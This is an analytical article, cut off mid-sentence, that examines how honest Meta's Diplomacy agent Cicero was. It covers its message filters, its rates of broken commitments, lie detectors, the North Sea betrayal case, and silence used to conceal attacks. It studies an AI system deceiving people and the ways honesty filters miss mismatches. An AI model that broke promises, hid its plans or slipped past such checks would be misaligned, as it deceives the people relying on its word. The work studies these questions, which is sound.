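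The filter acts only when the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it does, Cicero drops the three lowest-scoring candidates and picks at random from the rest. The researchers chose this over always sending the best candidate because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. If four of the eight candidates gave away an attack, Cicero could still send one of them.

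The two filters can give opposite results for the same message. A message warning Russia about the Barents Sea makes England's planned orders easier to predict, so it passes the correspondence filter, but it would probably score badly on value. A false promise to stay away would score well on value, because a reassured Russia defends less. The value score includes no penalty for being caught, since Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The value filter on its own would favour a useful lie over an honest warning. Only the training on intents and the correspondence filter make the lie less likely, and neither gives Cicero a reason to send the warning.

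## How often Cicero's messages matched its plans

A message can conflict with the plan Cicero had when it wrote the message, or with the orders it submitted at the end of the turn. Because Cicero keeps replanning, a message can match one and conflict with the other. Meta's researchers compared messages with plans while developing Cicero. University researchers later compared messages with orders in new games against people.

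### Expert ratings of unfiltered messages

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the three dialogue models from the perplexity comparison in 126 positions from human games. Two expert Diplomacy players read the messages before any filtering. They judged whether each message was consistent with the state of the game and with the agent's plan, and whether it was notably good by the standards of an average human. The published percentages convert to these counts:

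| What the model received | Consistent with the plan | Inconsistent with the plan | Inconsistent with the game state | Notably good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76.2% | 30 of 126 | 48 of 126 | 26 of 126 |
| Conversation and game state | 83.3% | 21 of 126 | 20 of 126 | 37 of 126 |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 92.9% | 9 of 126 | 16 of 126 | 47 of 126 |

Even the model given only the conversation, without the plan, produced messages consistent with the plan three-quarters of the time. Many Diplomacy messages, such as greetings, don't mention the sender's moves and so fit any plan. The 92.9% consistency rate therefore overstates the effect of the intents. The drop from 21 inconsistent messages to 9 is a better measure.

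That drop is probably real. If the two sets of messages were independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The drop from 30 to 21 after adding the game state could well be due to chance. The test also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate of Cicero's dialogue model, 9 in 126, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 13%.

Both experts co-wrote the paper. They knew that models had written all the messages but not which model had written which. This made them less likely to favor one model over another, but the 92.9% still depends on how strict they were. They also chose the 126 positions, for "interestingness". Players in an interesting position probably have more to say about their moves, and more to hide, so inconsistent messages are likely to be more common there than in ordinary play. Some inconsistent messages may name the wrong unit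 rather than make a false promise.

### What the correspondence filter let through

The correspondence filter blocks a message if it makes Cicero's planned orders look less likely. The researchers set its threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Experts had marked 20 of these messages, or 2%, as not matching the intent behind them. At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 65% of the mismatches and blocked 24% of the other messages.

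The filter caught 13 mismatches and missed 7, while blocking about 238 of the 993 messages that matched the plan. About 760 messages would have passed, and the 7 mismatches made up just under 1% of them, roughly half the error rate before filtering. About 19 of every 20 messages the filter blocked matched the plan, but blocking many of these did little harm. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found that most blocked messages tended to be bad dialogue or "generic waffle" rather than clear contradictions. In the league games against people, the filter blocked 19% of generated messages.

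There were only 20 mismatches to catch, so the true catch rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. The researchers also chose the filter's threshold and measured its accuracy on the same messages, so the filter would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

Even before filtering, the mismatch rate in this test was 2%, compared with 7% in the expert ratings. The main reason is probably that the 1,013 messages came from whole games, including greetings and routine replies, while the experts had picked the 126 positions because they were interesting. The early agent had also sent its messages in real games, so they had presumably passed whatever other checks it had at the time, whereas the rated messages were raw output.

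The remaining 1% is the better estimate of how often a typical message conflicted with Cicero's plan. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, so a 1% rate would mean about 50 mismatched messages, or slightly more than one per game. The rate is likely to be higher in tense positions. If the filter had screened the 126 rated messages with the same accuracy, about 3% of those that passed would still have conflicted with the plan.

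The filter doesn't compare a new message with Cicero's earlier ones. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy whether it could move an army from Apulia to Venice. Later it wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". The researcher playing Italy had to remind Cicero that it had suggested the move.

### Two dozen games with people who expected a bot

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games in which people filled 69 of the seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Unlike in Meta's league, the players knew in advance that they would face a computer, and turns lasted ten minutes instead of five. People sent 7,395 messages and Cicero sent 20,270.

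The researchers collected the messages and orders from each game. They also had the human players enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and logged Cicero's intents at the same point. Players marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false.

To find broken commitments, the researchers had to turn 27,665 informal messages into moves that a program could compare with orders. They used a semantic parser, a model that converts a sentence into a structured description of who does what. Parsing these messages is hard because players leave out details that are obvious from the map. A player who writes "I will support you there", for example, names neither the unit nor the place. Annotators labeled 8,878 passages from the human games in *It Takes Two to Lie* to train and test the parser. Half contained no game action,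 and only 598 stated one in full.

The parser's output scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with the human annotations, up from 22.8 before the researchers adapted it to Diplomacy. Many of its errors make it look as if a player broke a promise. In one exchange, Turkey asks Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agrees to do so if it loses Serbia. The parser read this as a promise to move *to* Serbia, and the program reported a broken commitment when Italy didn't go there.

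The researchers checked the program against expert judgments on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, of which the experts considered 20 to be lies, and it missed another 8 lies. Its precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) was 51%, and its recall (the share of lies it flagged) was 71%.

### Broken commitments and persuasion

The researchers also measured persuasion. They counted an attempt as successful if a player ended up ordering a suggested move they had not planned before the conversation. Their program was more accurate here, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 72%.

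| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people broke them to each other. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce if each message were independent, but messages from the same player in the same game are not independent.

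The comparison depends heavily on counting per message, because Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107. Counted per seat, the two were nearly equal, with Cicero breaking 1.3 commitments in a game and people breaking 1.4. Small talk would also lower an agent's per-message rate, because it adds messages that contain no commitments to break. The fairest measure would be the share of stated commitments that each side kept, but the published rates don't use it.

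Only about half of the cases the program flagged are likely to be real. If the program makes the same errors on messages from people and from Cicero, correcting for false alarms and misses lowers all the rates by about a quarter and leaves the comparison unchanged. This assumption is hard to check because Wongkamjan and colleagues give one accuracy figure for both groups together.

The 0.8% is close to the 1% of mismatches that remained after filtering in Meta's test, but the two figures measure different things. Broken commitments include honest promises that Cicero later abandoned, so one would expect more of them than mismatches. The figure may be lower than expected because the final version of Cicero was better than the early one, but the program may also have missed many broken commitments. It looked back only as far as the previous message, so it could miss an agreement that took several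 messages to reach.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, gives a much harsher verdict in Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article for one of the institutes involved. He calls Cicero's conversation over a game "garbage" and adds, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." This is hard to reconcile with a broken-commitment rate below 1%, unless May was thinking mainly of messages that promise no particular move. A vague or irrelevant message can fail to reflect what Cicero is doing without contradicting its orders.

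### Lies and suspicions

Cicero could not mark which of its own messages were lies, so the study does not report how often it lied. MetaAI_Official said on Reddit that Cicero doesn't lie intentionally, but sometimes doesn't do what it said it would because its plans change.

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. That is 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both numbers by all the messages that people sent. People lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, and the researchers suggest this may be because they believed Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

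Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, while only 17% said the same of the AI players.

But players were bad at spotting lies. Among messages between people, players suspected 162 and senders admitted that 45 were lies, but only five were both suspected and admitted. Players also got better at telling which opponents were bots as the game went on, and they may have distrusted Cicero because they knew it was a bot. Some of its messages may have looked like lies because they made no sense. The high rate of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that Cicero was dishonest, and better evidence that being fairly reliable about its moves didn't earn it much trust.

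The expert judgments have a similar weakness. In a sample of 1,611 sent messages, players marked 75 as lies, and the experts identified only three of these. The experts also labeled as lies 13 messages that the senders had not marked. Some of these were probably promises that the sender meant at the time and then broke. An expert reading the logs can see when a promise conflicts with an order, but not when someone lies about their feelings or intentions. The broken-commitment program's 71% recall therefore applies only to lies that an outsider could see, which excludes most of the lies that players admitted to.

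### A detector built from Cicero's own estimates

The lie detector from *Should I Trust You?* approaches the problem from the other side, by asking whether an offer would make a good trap. Suppose a sender asks a recipient to play $x'$ and promises to play $y'$ in return. Let $x$ and $y$ be what the recipient and the sender would play otherwise. For any pair of actions, let $R$ and $S$ be Cicero's estimates of the recipient's and the sender's future scores. Wongkamjan and colleagues calculate three quantities:

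$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= R(x', y') - R(x, y')\\
\text{switch} &= R(x', y') - R(x', y)\\
\text{edge} &= S(x', y) - S(x, y)
\end{aligned}$$

If England offers to support a German attack on Sweden, the bait is what Germany gains by accepting if England keeps its word. The switch is what Germany loses if England breaks it. The edge is what England gains by getting Germany to attack Sweden while following a different plan. A classifier combines these three numbers with the text of the message.

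In the test on human lies described earlier, correcting the extracted moves by hand raised the share of lies the detector found only from 24% to 30%, so poor parsing explains only a small part of what it misses. The researchers then ran the detector on a much larger collection of games from Meta. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and reviewers who compared the proposals with the final orders found that 73% of those were deceptive. At least 1% of the messages were therefore deceptive, and the detector probably missed many others.

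The researchers say this collection contains messages from both people and Cicero, but they report a single result for all of them, so that result gives no new honesty rate for Cicero.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which a language model compared each proposal with the orders Cicero would have expected from the sender. Only 28% of its alarms on the larger collection were correct. Most positions offer several reasonable moves, so a player can depart from the one Cicero expects without lying. Checking a message against an outsider's guess at the plan is much less reliable than checking it against the plan itself, but the latter is possible only if the agent records its plan.

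### Whether honesty helped Cicero win

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points in its 40 league games, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it was largely honest, in a game where dishonesty is common. An agent can therefore be mostly honest about its moves and still beat good players, though Cicero was also an excellent tactician, so these results don't show that honesty helped.

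Wongkamjan and colleagues lean towards tactics as the explanation. A copy of Cicero won 20 of their 24 games, which they take as a sign of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance, so the margin is less striking than it looks.

Isolating the effect of honesty would require playing the same planner against people with and without the link between its plans and its messages. Meta's team didn't do this, and according to MetaAI_Official it didn't test a silent agent against people either. The closest substitute is the simulated games mentioned earlier, in which one agent faced six identical opponents. The researchers played 280 games for each pairing, 40 with the single agent as each country. An average player would score 14.3%.

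| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% ± 1.7 | 14.3% |
| Without intents or any filters | 35.5% ± 1.8 | 14.5% ± 1.1 |
| With intents but no nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8 | not tested |
| Sending no messages | 13.7% ± 1.2 | not tested |
| Sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% ± 1.1 | 10.5% ± 1.0 |
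| Sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% ± 1.9 | 15.7% ± 1.2 |
| Sending more messages, without intents or filters | 52.0% ± 1.9 | not tested |

The size of the margins suggests that they are standard errors. If so, the 3.5-point rise without intents or filters could be due to chance. Removing only the nonsense filters produced almost the same score, so there is no sign that the intents themselves raised or lowered it.

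The amount of talk mattered far more, which is why Bakhtin and colleagues distrust the test. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents learned to reward the messages themselves, whatever their content, so they can't reward honesty.

In the simulation, the dialogue model without intents also only imitates people and doesn't set out to deceive anyone. Nobody tested a version that chose its lies to gain an advantage, so the results can't show whether honesty lowered Cicero's score.

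Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested the value of communication in 180 games played entirely between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three communicated in ordinary language in 60 games, sent only the game actions from their messages in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the remaining 60. The type of message made no clear difference. The best condition, game actions only, was worth 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres.

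If random messages work as well as real ones, their honesty can hardly matter, but this applies only when the recipients are copies of Cicero, which rely heavily on their own estimates of what each player stands to gain. The interval is also wide enough to include a benefit of almost one centre from real messages.

People responded to Cicero's messages, at least when they didn't know it was a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero played in the league games with those it would have chosen at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They counted the times one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Cicero took part in 2.6 such moves per game, compared with 2.1 under the orders it would have chosen at the start of the turn. The human players averaged 3.5. Conversation therefore helped Cicero coordinate, and coordination requires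 messages that describe reasonably accurately what each side will do. This is the best evidence that matching messages to plans was useful in play, but it is indirect, because the researchers didn't measure how many points the extra coordination was worth.

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later tested Cicero's moves and messages separately by offering them to people as advice. In 12 games with 41 players, they randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither on each turn. Players who received both gained the most supply centres, while suggested messages alone were associated with slightly worse results. This fits the view that Cicero's strength lies in its moves and that its messages are useful mainly alongside them, but the effects were small. Novices accepted only 6.3% of the suggested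 messages and experienced players 3.4%, though many players sent reworded versions.

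## Promises broken when the plan changed

Cicero based its messages on its plan at the time, but those messages had little effect on the orders it finally submitted. Whenever it replanned, an earlier promise mattered only because orders that fit the conversation received a small bonus.

### What a promise was worth

Let $a$ be one of the sets of orders Cicero is considering. In the design that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Cicero picks the set that solves

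$$\max_a \; u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

Here $u(a)$ is Cicero's expected score if it plays $a$ and everyone else plays the orders it predicts for them. The second term is the bonus, where $\tau(a)$ is the probability of $a$ under the dialogue-conditional action model.

Suppose Cicero is playing England and has promised to support Germany's attack on Sweden. Let $p$ be the orders that keep this promise and $b$ the orders that break it. England breaks the promise when

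$$u(b) - u(p) > \lambda \ln \frac{\tau(p)}{\tau(b)}.$$

If the promised orders are 100 times as likely as the betrayal, the right-hand side is 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. An average player ends with 1/7 of the points, or about 0.143, so England will break its promise if doing so gains it more than about a tenth of an average share.

A much firmer promise is worth only a little more, because the bonus grows with the logarithm:

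| Promised orders likelier than the betrayal by a factor of | Gain in expected score that outweighs the promise | As a fraction of an average share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.041 | 29% |

Suppose a game ends with five players holding 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 supply centres. If the player with 5 had taken one more from the player with 4, their share of the points would have risen from 9.8% to 14.0%, a gain of about 0.041. The promised orders would have to be about a million times more likely than the betrayal to outweigh the gain from that one centre.

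Promises probably had the least effect where betrayal was most tempting. The action model learned from the moves people made after talking, and people sometimes break their word. Bakhtin and colleagues describe removing suspected lies from the intent model's training data, but not from the action model's. In a position where human players often betray an ally, $\tau(b)$ should therefore be fairly high even after a clear promise, which shrinks the bonus for keeping the promise.

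The shortlist of candidate orders gave promises some extra protection. Cicero gathered up to 60 sets of orders for each player, half from the action model and half from a model that couldn't see the conversation. It kept the 35 to which the action model gave the highest probability. A betrayal that looked very unlikely after the conversation could be dropped at this stage, however much the player would have gained from it. But if it made the top 35, the formula applied to it as usual.

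The researchers deliberately made Cicero's own moves depend less on the conversation than the moves it predicted for other players. The planner drew $\lambda$ for those players from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, before adjusting for how uncertain the position was. Four of the six are at least three times Cicero's own $\lambda$. At the top value, a player whose promised orders were 100 times likelier than a betrayal would give up a gain of 1.4 to keep the promise, which is more than all the points in the game. Cicero thus allowed for opponents who would never break such a promise, but would itself give up a gain of only 0.014 to keep one.

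Bakhtin and colleagues sensibly wanted Cicero to be free to depart from typical human orders when those were poor. But $\tau$ combines what Cicero has said with what people usually do in such a position, and the formula has no separate term for keeping promises. Raising $\lambda$ would therefore have made Cicero keep more promises and also copy more human mistakes.

### How a believed promise can make betrayal pay

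The expected score $u$ leaves out part of the damage a betrayal does. The model that estimates it takes the board and recent orders as input, but none of the messages. An attack on an ally who trusted Cicero and the same attack on a declared enemy lead to the same position, so they get the same estimate.

The model can learn that attacks provoke retaliation, because it trained on simulated games with human-like play, but it can't account for the additional anger of someone who had been given a promise. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the team, says that "backstabbing tends to get devalued by CICERO". This may be why Cicero kept most of its promises. It generated them from orders that were already its best option, and those orders were often still the best at the deadline.

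The conversation does affect $u$ in another way, by changing what Cicero expects the other players to do. Suppose that peace with a neighbour is worth 0.18 to Cicero and an attack is worth 0.17. Cicero plans for peace and truthfully says so. The neighbour agrees, so Cicero now predicts that the neighbour will move its defenders elsewhere. If this raises the value of an attack to 0.20 while peace stays at 0.18, the gain of 0.02 exceeds the 0.014 that the promise is worth, so Cicero attacks.

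These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often this happened. It didn't happen every time. In the earlier truce example, Cicero expected England to withdraw and still pulled back its own fleet as agreed. But the "edge" in Wongkamjan and colleagues' lie detector measures a closely related temptation.

In another comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, the writer Gwern makes the general point that "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property". Gwern also suspects that training taught Cicero to value statements that later lead to profitable betrayals. This is less convincing, at least in its direct form, because the simulated training games contained no conversations. Cicero's value estimates could come to reflect which positions are good for an attack, but not which messages lead to them. Replanning against a trusting opponent could also lead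 to profitable betrayals without any such training.

### The case against Cicero's honesty

In *AI Deception*, Peter Park and colleagues examine transcripts of Cicero's games and conclude that it was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, so they don't need to show that Cicero had beliefs or intentions. They say a commitment must be honest when the speaker makes it, and the speaker must then keep it. They give three examples of Cicero failing one of these conditions.

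- Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that it was ready to attack.
- In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, an area that both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead.
- Cicero, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the human player running Russia, and broke it by attacking.

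The journal *Patterns* published the survey in May 2024, and news reports such as AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024) covered its findings. Park told Courthouse News that the team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players", contrary to Meta's claim.

Meta's claim was narrower than some of the coverage implied. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, wrote on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because its messages correspond to its current plans, but that it sometimes changes its mind. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reported both halves. *AI Deception* quotes only the first half when it introduces the claim, though it addresses changes of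 mind in its discussion of the North Sea.

Other descriptions left out the qualification. Meta's *AI Gameplay*, a page promoting the project, has a heading about using honesty as a tactic, and Vice wrote that the designers had made the AI "totally honest". Neither description fits, because the agent could break a promise to gain a tenth of an average share.

Meta told the New York Post in 2024 that the models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy" (reply reproduced on the blog Prophecy Update, 2024). This may reassure people who worry about Cicero being used elsewhere, but it doesn't contradict any of the three cases.

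The two sides mostly apply different tests. The developers compare a message with Cicero's plan when the message is sent, while Park and colleagues also compare it with what Cicero did later. A promise that Cicero made sincerely and then dropped passes the first test but fails the second. Only the North Sea case directly challenges the developers under their own test, because Park and colleagues say that Cicero never intended to keep that promise.

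*AI Deception* gives selected examples but no rate. In the later games with human players, fewer than 1% of Cicero's messages contained a detected broken commitment, and Lee reports that it was less deceptive than the people it played. "Expert liar" is therefore too strong a description of its usual behaviour, though a low average rate doesn't show what happened in a particular game.

### The promise to defend the North Sea

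Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a LessWrong post, goes through the same messages in order, and in its account Cicero's plan was less settled at the start. Cicero first asked Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea. It then agreed to support England there. Finally, it told Germany to move in and remarked that England thought it had French support.

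The message to England was honest only if Cicero's orders at that moment included support for the English fleet. A support order fits a promise to help "if anyone invades", since a player submits it in advance and it matters only if an attack comes. In that case, the plan would have changed twice, from attacking England to supporting it and back again.

Cicero's design allows its plan to change between messages. The order of the messages shows that Cicero had considered an attack before it made the promise, but not that it was still planning one when it wrote to England. The post concedes that Cicero could technically have dropped the attack by then, but dismisses this reading as absurd.

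The two reversals may have been connected, which would make it less of a coincidence that both happened in a single turn. A friendly exchange with England would make cooperation look more likely and could lead Cicero to plan to support England. Once England was relying on that support, an attack would become more attractive. In this way, Cicero could have reached the betrayal through a series of plans that it reported truthfully.

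There are simpler explanations too. The dialogue model may have written a reassurance that didn't match its intent, and the correspondence filter may have missed it, as it missed about a third of the mismatches in Meta's test. Or the promise may have meant that France would come to England's aid on later turns, after an invasion. In that case, it depended on future orders that Cicero had predicted by imitating people rather than planned.

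Neither *AI Deception* nor the LessWrong post reports the intents behind these messages, so they can't show which explanation is right. The most sinister explanation is that Cicero stored a plan to deceive England and based its messages to England on a false plan. The published design makes this unlikely, because the program had no component for choosing a false set of orders.

The last message to Germany is the hardest to defend. The dialogue model's input includes Cicero's conversations with all the other players, so it probably included the promise to England when the model wrote that England expected French support. This doesn't prove the promise was insincere when Cicero made it. But by then the system had described England's false belief, and it still had no mechanism for correcting that belief.

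According to the LessWrong post, what goes on inside Cicero matters much less than whether its words and actions look deceptive and harm another player. That is reasonable from England's point of view, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next case needs to know the cause. A better filter would catch a message that contradicts Cicero's plan, but it wouldn't help when the message was true and the plan changed afterward.

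### Promises about turns that Cicero had not planned

The other two cases are easier to explain, because both agreements were meant to last.

Under the developers' test, Cicero's agreement to a demilitarised zone was honest as long as its current plan kept its units out of the zone. But the agreement also covered later turns, which the planner had not evaluated. When the planner ran again and rated an attack with Germany higher, Cicero's proposal to Germany was also honest, because it matched the new plan.

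A LessWrong commenter quoted in *We need to talk about Cicero* doubts that such agreements were commitments. In the commenter's view, when Cicero writes that it will keep Galicia demilitarised, it is producing the phrase that winning players tend to use in that position. This understates the effect of training on intents, which tied messages to orders for the current turn, but it is close to right about later turns.

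Austria's agreement with Russia has the same weakness. On later turns, the agreement could affect the planner only through $\tau$, and only if it was recent enough to fit into the model's limited input. When Russia asked why Austria had attacked, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take its gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. The planner may have predicted this, since it estimates what other players will do. But the dialogue model receives the planned orders without the reasons for them, so the answer isn't good evidence of why the plan changed.

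Cicero could therefore have made both agreements based on an honest plan for the current turn, and probably did. They are broken commitments rather than clear lies. They also show that the developers' test is weak for long-term promises, because Cicero could pass it while offering an alliance for the rest of the game based only on its orders for one turn.

Conditional promises raise a related problem because an intent is a plain list of orders and can't express "I'll support you if you support me". The invented lines of agreement meant that the training label for a conditional offer showed both players doing their part. During a game, Cicero could propose orders that it rated as unlikely, so it might make such an offer without expecting the other player to accept. If the player did accept, Cicero had to plan again, and the new plan didn't have to include Cicero's half of the bargain.

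### One machine for orders and six for messages

In the fast league games, a message could be out of date before Cicero sent it, because Cicero planned its moves and wrote its messages on separate machines.

Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to support England. The machine that handles messages to England starts writing one that promises support. Five seconds later, Germany offers to join an attack on England. The machine responsible for orders switches to the attack, but only a message from England can interrupt the machine writing to England. Twenty seconds later, that machine promises support that Cicero no longer plans to give. The program gave the dialogue model a real plan and the model described it correctly, but the message was false by the time England received it.

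This could be what happened in the North Sea, if that game was a league game, though the messages alone can't confirm it. The machines could also reach different plans without any new message, because each used its own random samples. Before planning again, the league version added only ten new candidate sets of orders each for Cicero and for every player who had written. This saved time, but it meant two machines could compare slightly different lists.

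Slower games would remove most of these delays, but Cicero could still change its plan after its last message. In the basic design, it replans after every message it sends or receives, so it always makes its final plan after its last message. That plan will often match what Cicero said, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

### No reason to send a warning

A player who drops a promise can limit the damage by saying so before the deadline. If England tells Germany that its fleet is no longer available, Germany can call off the attack on Sweden and use its own fleet for something else. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares this to two people who have agreed to share a flat, one of whom then gets a dream job in another town. Telling the other person straight away is very different from saying nothing for weeks, even though the change of mind is the same. According to the post, Cicero never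 gave such a warning.

Nothing in Cicero's design would have led it to warn England that the plan had changed. The model that decided when to write didn't have access to the intents, so a change of plan couldn't prompt a message. If Cicero wrote to England for some other reason, the dialogue model received the new orders without any note that they had replaced a promise. It would have had to detect the conflict with its own earlier message and mention it, which people who are about to attack seldom do. The value filter could then discard the warning because it would help England defend itself.

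Cicero also had little time to send messages. In the league, it waited at least 15 seconds before sending each one, and longer if the message took longer to plan and write. The training data didn't record when turns began or ended, and the researchers found that the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or even after it. If Cicero's plan changed in the last few seconds, its orders could change too, but it would have had no time to tell anyone, even if its designers had wanted it to.

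Cicero could have warned other players about some changes of plan with little harm to its own position. If England needs its fleet at home for defence and has nothing against Germany, telling Germany helps both countries, whereas a warning before an attack on Germany would ruin the surprise. Cicero treated the two situations alike because it had no record of which promises it had dropped. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* describes a stricter approach, in which Diplomacy agents can agree to binding contracts.

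### Whether it is honest to promise a plan one expects to revise

*Lying and deception in games*, a paper in economic theory, distinguishes lying from deception, which participants in the dispute over Cicero tend to conflate. Lying depends on a message's accepted meaning, while deception depends on how the audience interprets it, so a speaker can deceive someone without lying.

Cicero's promises were nearly always true if "I'll support you" means only that support is in the speaker's current orders. But Cicero could hardly ever truthfully say it had made a decision and would stick to it, because it made no final decisions until the deadline. Most listeners probably understand the promise as something in between, that the plan can change but only for a good reason.

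Germany mainly cares how likely the support is to arrive. Suppose Cicero's plans of this kind last until the deadline seven times out of ten, but Germany expects them to last nine times out of ten. Germany will then attack Sweden more often than it should, even if every promise accurately reports Cicero's current plan. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often Cicero's plans lasted, although this would be easy to calculate from a log of its intents.

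The second condition in *AI Deception*, that the speaker must keep the promise, is too strict. Under it, a player who broke a promise because they had to defend their own territory would count as dishonest even if they told their ally at once. *We need to talk about Cicero* makes the same objection, while agreeing that Cicero did lie. A better standard would require the speaker to expect the plan to last about as long as the listener will assume, and to give notice if it doesn't. Cicero did not estimate how long its plans would last and had no way to give notice when they changed, so it fails this standard even if all its promises were sincere.

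Cicero's promises are arguably less misleading in Diplomacy than they would be between, say, a buyer and a supplier, because Diplomacy players expect betrayal and discount what they hear. In the later games, people broke commitments to each other more often per message than Cicero did. But a listener has to know roughly how much to discount, and experience with human players is a poor guide to an agent that reconsiders everything after each message.

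It is also doubtful that Cicero knew it would replan. When it wrote a promise, neither its planner nor its dialogue model represented the chance that the next message would lead it to change its orders. Its developers did know, and Lewis said so publicly after the league had ended. During the games, the other players hadn't been told that one of their opponents was a machine, or how little its promises affected its decisions.

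## Silence, excuses and statements that no planned move covered

Cicero could also mislead people without promising anything, by not writing to them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, includes an account of this by Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. When Cicero planned to attack a player, or to do something else that player would dislike, it generated messages that were honest about its plan. The filter that checks whether a message helps Cicero then rejected all of them, so Cicero sent nothing. Zijlstra says the same thing sometimes happened when an ally turned down Cicero's proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

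### How honest messages led to silence

Suppose Cicero is playing England and plans to send a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. The dialogue model bases its messages on that order, so they tend to reveal the move or hint at it, and the value filter gives such messages lower scores because they warn Russia. Cicero's training and the correspondence filter also make a denial unlikely, so Cicero may have little left to send to a player it plans to attack.

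The researchers built neither the dialogue model nor the value filter to deceive anyone. The concealment came from combining the two.

Zijlstra's explanation doesn't quite match the published design. The value filter acts in only about 15% of cases, and then it drops just three of the eight candidate messages, so it could not have rejected all of them on its own.

Other parts of Cicero may account for the rest. The nonsense classifiers and the correspondence filter also removed many messages, as did a rule against short ones. This rule blocked any message of fewer than 20 characters if it was Cicero's first to that player in the turn, or if the previous one had also been short. It was meant to prevent dull exchanges, but it also removed easy non-answers such as "Sounds good". In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from the league, the rule blocked 133.

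The model that decided whether Cicero sent a message is another likely cause of the silence. It was trained on human games, in which people often ignore messages they would rather not answer. Bakhtin and colleagues note that silence can be useful when another player "suggests an undesirable plan", one of the situations Zijlstra describes. They adjusted the model on 59 examples in which annotators had decided whether a message deserved a reply, and its decisions matched theirs 92% of the time. Its inputs didn't include Cicero's intent, but the board and the conversation often show that two players are about to come into conflict. If this model caused much of the silence, removing the value filter would not have been enough to make Cicero warn its victims.

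Dharna and colleagues present the silence as a strategy that Cicero learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. This is probably wrong, because Cicero's reinforcement learning used games without conversation and so could not have taught it when to stop writing.

Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the team, remembers Cicero as more forthcoming. He told Vice that as Cicero became more truthful, it became more likely to tell a player that it was about to attack them, yet it still performed better. He said Cicero didn't volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. Both accounts could be true of different moments in the games, but neither includes numbers. *We need to talk about Cicero* notes that Meta released the transcripts, so someone could count how often Cicero wrote to a player on the turn it attacked them.

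Goff announces attacks because a player who tells the truth about them is easier to believe when promising peace. The value filter ignored such long-term effects, so it may have overestimated how much a warning would hurt the sender. When the researchers tested the filter, in 62% of comparisons experts preferred the messages it kept to those it dropped. But the experts compared individual messages, so the test doesn't show whether holding back warnings helped over a whole game.

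Silence also gives something away. Suppose Cicero attacks a certain neighbour on 20% of turns. It writes to that neighbour on 90% of the peaceful turns but on only 30% of the turns when it attacks. These numbers are invented, but with them the chance of an attack after a silence is

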